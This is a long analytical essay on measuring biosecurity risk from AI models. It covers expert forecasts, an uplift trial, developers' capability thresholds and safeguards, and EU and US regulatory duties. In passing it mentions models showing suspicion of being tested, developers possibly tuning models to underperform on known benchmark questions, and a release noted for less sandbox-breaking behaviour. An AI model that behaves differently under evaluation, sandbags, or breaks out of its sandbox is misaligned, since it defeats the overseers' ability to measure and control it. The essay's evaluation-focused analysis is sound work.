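Without data on actual attacks, researchers can judge what a test result means by asking informed people how much it would change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT.

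Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert should then have raised the risk estimate fivefold.

The 0.3% figure already included some allowance for rapid progress. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists and gives a risk of 1.5% in that case, this possibility alone contributes 0.15 percentage points to the overall estimate. A consistent forecaster with these two estimates couldn't have given the event more than a 20% chance, because it would then have accounted for the entire 0.3%. (Medians from a group don't have to fit together this neatly.)

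Later in 2025, the institute surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before its results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had outscored the virologists by then and the survey used a broader definition that counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, whatever the number of deaths. This is a reason to doubt that people would react to a test result as strongly as they predict, although the two surveys had different forecasters, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own earlier forecast.

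Most of the 77 forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do in the laboratory.

| Group | Expected success, internet only | Expected success, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' figures were the closest and the virologists' were the furthest off, mainly because the virologists overestimated novices in general. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's later estimates, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With only 17 virologists, their accuracy about AI's effect could be luck. Still, an expert can estimate roughly how much AI helps beginners even after badly misjudging how hard the task is for them.

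Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included accidents at professional laboratories, and evidence about novices has little bearing on those. The range of estimates did narrow noticeably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

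Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, whereas a test score alone had multiplied it by five in the earlier survey. If forecasters regarded laboratory results as closer to actual harm, one would expect the laboratory result to raise the estimate more than the test score did. The earlier experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would also help people in the laboratory, but the trial has since weakened that assumption.

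After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the larger uplift that SecureBio and RAND consider possible, so repeating the trial would be informative. But 7% of 77 people is about five and 11% is about eight, a difference too small for a trial of the same size to detect reliably.

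## Do capability thresholds give a timely and reliable warning?

A developer can't wait for a repeat of the Active Site trial before each model release. It has to decide from the test results it can get, usually by comparing them with a capability threshold. In that comparison, a low score is usually stronger evidence than a high one.

A low score can rule out a danger. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through the whole process. The beginner would also need supplies, practical skill and the ability to tell good advice from bad, so a high score doesn't by itself establish the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes two tests of biological design as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the abilities in question.

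Even to rule out a dangerous capability, a test must cover something an attacker can't do without, and the testers must get the model's best performance. On one long virology task, Anthropic regards a score of 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77, although two weaker models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, so it didn't treat the lower score as a real decline in capability. That seems sensible, but a rule based on this score alone would have cleared the strongest of the three models and flagged the other two.

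A test also can no longer clear models once they all pass its threshold. On VCT, Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches the virologists' average of 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 had scored roughly twice that by April 2025, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. VCT can still separate models to some extent, but it hasn't been able to clear a leading one for more than a year. When a test is fully saturated, all models score so high that it can't rank them either.

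Developers can write harder tests, which let them rule out danger again for a while, but confirming a danger is much harder. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Developers have mostly relied on judgement instead.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

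In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. They included filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of harmful content, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required them if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections later.

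Part of the evidence came from the planning exercise whose scoring Ho and Berg found unclear. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft plans, with or without Claude, and the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. If the scores were out of ten with a standard deviation of two, a trial with groups of ten could reliably detect only a difference of more than 2.5 points, so a trial of this size was poorly suited to ruling out the danger.

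The trial and a set of automated tests supplied the measurements. The concern, based on a threat scenario, was extended help with the whole path to a weapon, not isolated facts. The company concluded that all this was not reassuring enough, but that was its own opinion.

The decision was timely because Anthropic began preparing before any model clearly needed the protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says work had started even though the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. Starting early is one way to address RAND's concern about safeguards that take years to build, though filters on an online service are much quicker to introduce than a national system for detecting outbreaks.

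OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use other software on a user's behalf. Its threshold for "High" capability is again a small scenario, in which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. The measurements included outside biology tests by SecureBio, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Acting without proof was a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then gave GPT-5's main reasoning model the same rating, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

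NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI's High rating as good practice for other developers. But the rating is harder to interpret because "High" can mean either that OpenAI found the ability or that it couldn't rule it out.

Google DeepMind's stated position is similar. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share roughly the same threshold but can still collect different evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or four other developers. More recently, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described Google DeepMind's approach as automated tests combined with specialist teams' attempts to bypass safeguards. A finding that a model is below the threshold may therefore be much better supported at one company than at another.

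### False alarms and missed dangers

A developer that adds safeguards before it has proof of danger will sometimes add them to a model that isn't dangerous. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones, and one model in ten is dangerous. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

| | Test raises an alarm | Test clears the model | Total |
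|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All models | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The test catches nine in ten dangerous models, but only 90 of its 270 alarms, or one in three, are correct because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. Its clearances are far more reliable, with only one in 73 wrong.

These proportions change as AI improves. If half of all models were dangerous, 82% of the same test's alarms would be correct, but one in nine of its clearances would be wrong. A developer that kept using the test because its clearances had always been reliable would be relying on clearances that were becoming less reliable.

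The right response depends on the cost of each error. Suppose safeguards cost £10 million per model and prevent all the harm a dangerous model would cause. After an alarm, they are worth adding if a dangerous model would cause more than £30 million of harm on average, because one alarm in three is right. After a clearance, they are worth adding only if the average harm would exceed £730 million. Between these figures, the developer should add safeguards only after an alarm. Above £730 million, it should add them to every model, regardless of the test result. Anyone who thinks a dangerous model could plausibly lead to a pandemic would put the average harm well above that figure, which makes the precautionary decisions of 2025 easy to defend.

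The £10 million is the number to question, because the main burden of a filter may fall on researchers whose work it blocks. Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the version for general use, and its filters pass many biology requests to an older model. Anthropic started with broad filters so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Two months after launch, it cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November, blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If neither change weakened the protection, most of the requests blocked in June were harmless.

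More precise filters are hard to build because harmful and useful research can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

A missed danger is still the worse error if it leads to an epidemic, because the developer can't undo an epidemic. The developer can correct a false alarm within weeks, as these reductions show, if it looks for mistakes and is willing to loosen a safeguard. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the only full precaution is to withhold it, and a false alarm then denies researchers the model altogether.

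### Claude Mythos 5 and the second threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle to new weapons, so that a well-funded team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

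In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The burden of proof differs between CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it would assign that rating by default unless it found compelling evidence against it. For CB-2, it placed Mythos 5 near the border and concluded that the model fell short. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 required stronger protections unless a model was demonstrably well below a threshold, so it would presumably have required them for a model near the border.

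Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 was a mixture of measurements, scenarios and opinions.

| Evidence | Kind | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing genetic sequences at a computer | Measurement | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists |
| Predicting how altered gene-therapy viruses behave | Measurement | Best of the models tested, and less easily misled by unhelpful data |
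| Protecting a crop from an invented disease | Scenario, marked by experts | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Planning a catastrophic attack | Scenario, marked by experts | None of the five teams' plans was free of critical gaps |
| Probing by specialists | Expert opinion | The strongest model they had assessed, but weak at original ideas and strategic judgement |

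Anthropic considered the crop exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and all had Mythos 5. In 16 hours, the teams produced plans that expert markers estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic thought the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

The exercise can't show this convincingly. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would otherwise have been. There were also only six teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. If a specialist team had a 60% chance of beating any given generalist team, that would happen about 12% of the time under a simple ranking model. The result therefore favours equality only slightly over a modest advantage for specialists.

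The case against CB-2 relied more on opinion. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also tended to follow a user's plan even after identifying flaws in it. Anthropic also cited its general beliefs that AI performs worse in real work than on tidy tests and that getting the best from a model takes considerable scientific skill. Anthropic couldn't check whether the model's designs would work, because it did not make them.

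Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could reduce some of these weaknesses, including invented citations and the model's tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. If a model is cleared because of such faults, the clearance covers only the model as testers used it. Someone with better software might get more from it a few months later.

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway, adding the new biology filters to Fable 5 and planning to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities. It also used a threat scenario to identify a risk that none of the tests could detect, which was that a state might obtain the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. Anthropic thought a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of succeeding, though it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

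### What would count as crossing?

In July, Anthropic again assigned CB-1 but not CB-2 to Claude Opus 5, and in September it did the same for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". For weaker models, Anthropic can argue by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one, so an assessment of the stronger model can cover the weaker. This saves a lot of testing, but if the first judgement is wrong, every judgement that relies on it repeats the mistake.

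Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise. Markers estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Thirteen of the 16 people on one task, and 14 of the 16 on the other, said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. No report has yet scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

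Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The published figures don't answer this. The crop exercise in June used a different task, so its average estimate of 72.5 days saved can't be compared with later estimates. Someone who looked only at days saved might wrongly think the models had since become much less helpful. Anthropic could keep one task the same from model to model and say beforehand what result would change its decision, such as a feasibility score of six out of ten from a team without a specialist. Critics might call that number arbitrary, but they could at least check whether a model had reached it.

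He doubts that the current method would detect a sudden change in advance. Assessors may also miss the cumulative effect of small improvements. If each model is only slightly better than the last and they mostly ask what has changed, no single release may seem to justify a different conclusion.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when the company released Opus 4 did not publicly define the fourth level. Anthropic nevertheless said it had ruled out the need for that level. A spokesperson described the 2023 policy as outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. Companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they understood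 the technology, but readers could hardly check Anthropic's claim without seeing how the level was defined.

The wording of CB-2 has changed too. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The weapons had to be capable of damage beyond past events such as COVID-19. By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the threshold required a model to replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record of company policies, notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. But the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as an "updated threshold".

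Less than two weeks after the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That seems close to the significant help described in the old threshold, although the old wording specified moderately resourced teams. Still, it would have been harder to argue that Mythos 5 fell below the old threshold than the new one.

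There is a reasonable argument for the new wording. Almost any good research tool helps experts significantly, so the old threshold might have caught models that added little danger. Whether a model can replace a scarce specialist is a clearer test, and the lack of such a specialist is closer to what might stop a real programme. Even so, the change moved the threshold from helping experts to replacing them just as models were becoming very good at helping. A company that rewords a threshold could judge its next model under both versions and publish both results, so that readers could see whether the change affected the outcome.

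### Who chooses and marks the tests

Kumari reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. For the Mythos 5 assessment, Deloitte and SecureBio helped develop or run biology tests, and a biotechnology company marked one of the design tasks. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and one of its officers made the final determination. Anthropic staff also decided how much weight to give each result, which for CB-2 mattered more than any single score.

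*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but finds the support for this thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If one specialist in four would find that a model could replace them, the chance that none of three specialists would report this is 42%, compared with about 6% for ten.

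The reviewers also suspect that the automated genetic-design test understated the model's ability. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to about $50 worth of text. In June, Anthropic had found that giving models more time, more text and eight earlier attempts to learn from improved most of their results on this task. That supports the suspicion, although the earlier attempts may have helped more than the larger budget did.

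They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although outsiders had examined other risks. They suggest that a third party see the unpublished evidence and reach its own conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. Help Net Security says that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, which had run the crop exercise, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release.

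In the invented example of 1,000 models, if another laboratory used an equally accurate test on the 270 models that raised an alarm, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and 36 of the 180 safe ones. About 69% of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous, up from a third after the first test. However, a developer that applied safeguards only to models flagged by both tests would leave nine more dangerous models unprotected. These figures assume that the two laboratories' errors are unrelated. If both use the same flawed questions, the second test will mostly repeat the errors of the first.

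Outside testers can't remove every source of error, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models.

Outside evaluators are not always fully independent either. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could repeat companies' tests, but Hindustan Times reports that the lab is to receive up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its government funding. This support would not necessarily bias the lab's results, and is less likely to if the lab can publish unwelcome findings without the companies' permission.

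Developers also assess whether their safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safeguards, objects that the company did not say whether it had put in place the security controls for a High model, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded its own February verdict as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but even an early warning from a threshold may protect no one if the safeguard it triggers is off.

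Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for mandatory outside testing and for independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could have checked whether every system that needed the filters had them.

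## What laws and official guidance ask developers to produce

European law already partly meets Amodei's call for outside testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers biological weapons, calls on developers to produce threat scenarios, test results, risk estimates and capability thresholds.

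Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's drafters assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

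These duties don't cover most biological tools because they aren't general-purpose models, and many need little computing power. But a signatory has to consider the other software its model may work with. If a language model can operate a protein-design tool, the language model's developer should assess the combination, even though the tool's developer may have no duties under the chapter.

### Scenarios, tests and tiers in the EU code

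The code requires every signatory to assess four risks. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing their potential impact. For each risk, the developer must produce five things.

| Required item | Kind of evidence | What the code specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Scenario | "Appropriate" in number and detail |
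| Model evaluations | Indicator | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing |
| Risk model | Scenario informed by measurements | Must build on the risk scenarios |
| Risk estimate | Numbers or words | Must cover both probability and severity |
| Risk tiers | Indicator | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one tier the model hasn't reached |

The code sets out the duty to write scenarios in one sentence, which doesn't require a scenario to name an actor, an agent, a way of obtaining the agent or a route to harm. An inspector would therefore find it hard to show that a vague scenario broke the code.

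A vague scenario can also weaken the tests. Under the code, testers trying to get a model's best performance must at least match the abilities of the attackers in the relevant scenario. If the scenario describes only a beginner with a chatbot, testers may not need to try the specialised software that a well-funded team would use. The resulting scores could be accurate and reproducible but provide little information about what a more capable attacker could do with the model.

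The code is much more precise about attackers who might steal a model. It requires protection against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. An auditor could hire a team of that size and see whether it gets in. Nobody could test a biological scenario so directly, but specifying the attacker's training, budget and time would at least settle whom the tests should represent.

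The tiers are the code's version of capability thresholds. A developer may use different criteria for some other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks, so a narrative alone is not enough to justify releasing a model that might help with biological weapons. Developers must also define a tier above the model's current level. This stops them from claiming that a model falls short of a level they haven't defined, which was the complaint about Claude Opus 4.

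The code constrains the risk estimate much less. Developers may give a rating such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Both a calculation like Righetti's and a rating like those in the Combating Terrorism Center's study would qualify. The code requires measurement for the threshold but allows judgement for the overall risk, much as the National Academies' strategy uses indicators to decide when a fuller assessment is due.

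The code requires tests to have external validity, meaning that they are suitable proxies for how a model behaves outside the test. This resembles predictive validity, which biology benchmarks have yet to demonstrate. But the code suggests that developers can show external validity by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. A developer could document that its virology quiz involves no laboratory work without knowing whether the quiz predicts success in a laboratory.

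### What a developer must tell the AI Office

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from Anthropic, provided the conditions are specific. A condition such as "if capabilities increase significantly" would be too vague to help.

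The developer also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose it thinks a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test. Sampling error could understate the model's ability by five points, and better software has typically raised its earlier models' scores by seven points within a few months of release. The developer should then act at 48%. Under the code, the margin should allow for both of these problems, as well as for safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off, but the company chooses the size of the margin.

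For each relevant test, the report must describe the tasks, the scoring, the attempts to get the model's best performance and, where possible, how the model's results compare with people's. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five examples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check the scoring. If 10% of answers were scored incorrectly, someone who read five examples would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the errors, compared with 96% for someone who read 30. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and should when a score is close to a tier.

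Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Twenty days is long enough to run benchmarks and short planning exercises, but not a laboratory trial like Active Site's. The code lists human uplift studies as an example of acceptable tests, but a developer that relied on one would probably have to use results from an older model.

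The code lets a developer skip some of this work if a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The developer must show that it foresees no materially different threat scenario and that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8. If the older model no longer counts as safe, the code gives the developer six months to find another suitable model for comparison or complete the skipped work.

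CSET points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but have to set their criteria in advance, so they can't simply adjust their tolerance before a release. They can revise the criteria later, but they must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five working days of approving it. The AI Office could then ask whether a rewording like that of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold changed the result for a model about to be released.

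Developers must also forecast when they will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, though they may give a range of dates. If several companies expected to reach the same biological tier within 18 months, a government could start work on safeguards that take years to build, even though no model had yet triggered a rule.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand information, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

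The Commission can also test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online connection or its source code. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission selects those experts and how developers must provide access.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A threat scenario without an evaluation would not meet that condition. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The clause granting that power does not mention an evaluation and says only that the request must be "necessary and appropriate".

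The AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The answers could show how much outside biological testing takes place, although the Commission has not said which companies it asked.

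*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". A recall would be effective for an online service but much less so for an open-weight model, so assessment before release matters most for open-weight models.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation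 results.

That capacity depends on staffing. When the code came out, its drafters recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff and be able to compete for leading technical experts. A small office could check that a report contains every required item, but it would need people who understand both laboratory work and AI models to judge whether the report's biological scenarios leave out an important attacker.

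### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national duty, but states have acted ahead of the federal government. In its July 2026 update to *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a policy group at the Atlantic Council, said that no federal framework required developers to evaluate a model's biological risk before releasing it.

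California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The 2001 anthrax letters would fall below the casualty threshold, while Righetti's scenario of 10,000 deaths is far above it.

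The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that is available in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model of this kind. A company assessing its model under SB 53 therefore has a reason to compare the model with the internet, as most uplift trials do. But the law doesn't require such a trial, and a company can't tell from a list of public sources whether a beginner would have found and understood them without help.

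SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds, how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use outside evaluators. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't prescribe tests or scenarios or require an independent audit. But a company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can enforce a specific promise, such as a commitment to add filters above a stated score, more easily than a promise to consider relevant threats.

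New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Both laws regulate what companies disclose more than how dangerous their models may be.

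US federal guidance gives more detail about method but has no legal force. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It advises developers to start with threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and for what purpose, and then measure the abilities such misuse would require. This order addresses the weakness in the EU code's scenarios because a reader can ask which test corresponds to which attacker.

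In 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, including on biological tasks. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily. Government testers have an advantage over private ones because they may know from intelligence what real attackers are trying to do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues that developers need this threat information from the government, and that federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models.

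### How a duty changes what companies do

Numbers are easier to audit, but a company can choose to report the favourable ones. Suppose a rule applies to any model that scores above 50% on a recognised virology test, and there are four such tests. A model right at the threshold has an even chance of exceeding it on each test. If the results are independent, the model has a 94% chance of scoring 50% or below on at least one test, which a company required to report only one result could choose. If the company had to report all four, and one score above 50% was enough to trigger the rule, the model would fall outside the rule only 6% of the time.

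The EU code partly prevents such selection by requiring developers to report all relevant test results. It can't stop a developer from adjusting a model to do worse on known questions while keeping most of its useful ability. Private tests run by outsiders make this harder. The code also requires open-ended testing, which helps because a developer can't prepare a model for questions that haven't been written yet.

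Assessors can update scenarios more quickly than benchmarks. When agents learned to operate biological tools, an assessor could add that ability to a scenario immediately, whereas a benchmark for it took time to build. This speed is useful under the code, which requires developers to update their reports if a model gains new tools or is integrated into new kinds of software. A company must normally update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

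Letting companies choose their own threat scenarios makes the scenarios hard to enforce. Suppose one company considers a beginner who fails for lack of supplies, and another considers a trained biologist who already works in a laboratory. The companies might both conclude that their similar models pose a moderate risk, for different reasons, or they might reach opposite conclusions. An inspector can't say that either company chose the wrong attacker. A regulator could instead describe two or three attackers in its guidance and let companies add others, which would make reports comparable without limiting the assessment to a fixed list.

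Publishing either kind of evidence could help an attacker. A detailed scenario could show which route experts consider most promising, and a table of scores could show which model to use. Under the EU code, developers give the AI Office the full report, apart from any redactions that national security laws require. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. SB 53 allows companies to remove material from published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets. Outsiders then have to trust that companies aren't using these exceptions to hide embarrassing material.

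### What practitioners ask for

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Washington of more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants saw slow testing as the main obstacle to good policy. One observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Requiring each model to be tested before release would shorten that delay, provided the tests were up to date.

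The participants wanted tests to reflect how people really use AI, including several models and tools in one workflow. They warned against assuming that impressive answers lead to real ability or that today's obstacles will last. They favoured publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with selected people, which is close to the arrangement in the EU code.

Two of the resulting policy options concern evidence. The US government could create a programme to measure uplift rapidly and repeatedly, and Congress could fund a longer research effort combining cheap benchmarks with real-world studies. The Federation lists these for discussion, not as recommendations that every participant endorsed. It doesn't say how a rapid programme would measure uplift in laboratory work, which is the slowest part to test. A practical version might run benchmarks on every model and a laboratory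 trial once or twice a year, as Righetti proposes.

The other options don't depend on knowing how dangerous a particular model is. They include better screening of DNA orders, managed access to biological capabilities and clearer responsibilities among federal agencies. Some participants called measures that help across many threats "no-regret", but the report uses BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological agents in cities, to show how such a measure can fail. BioWatch often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes, and officials lost trust in it. A capability threshold that flagged every new model could likewise lose the trust of the people who are supposed to respond.

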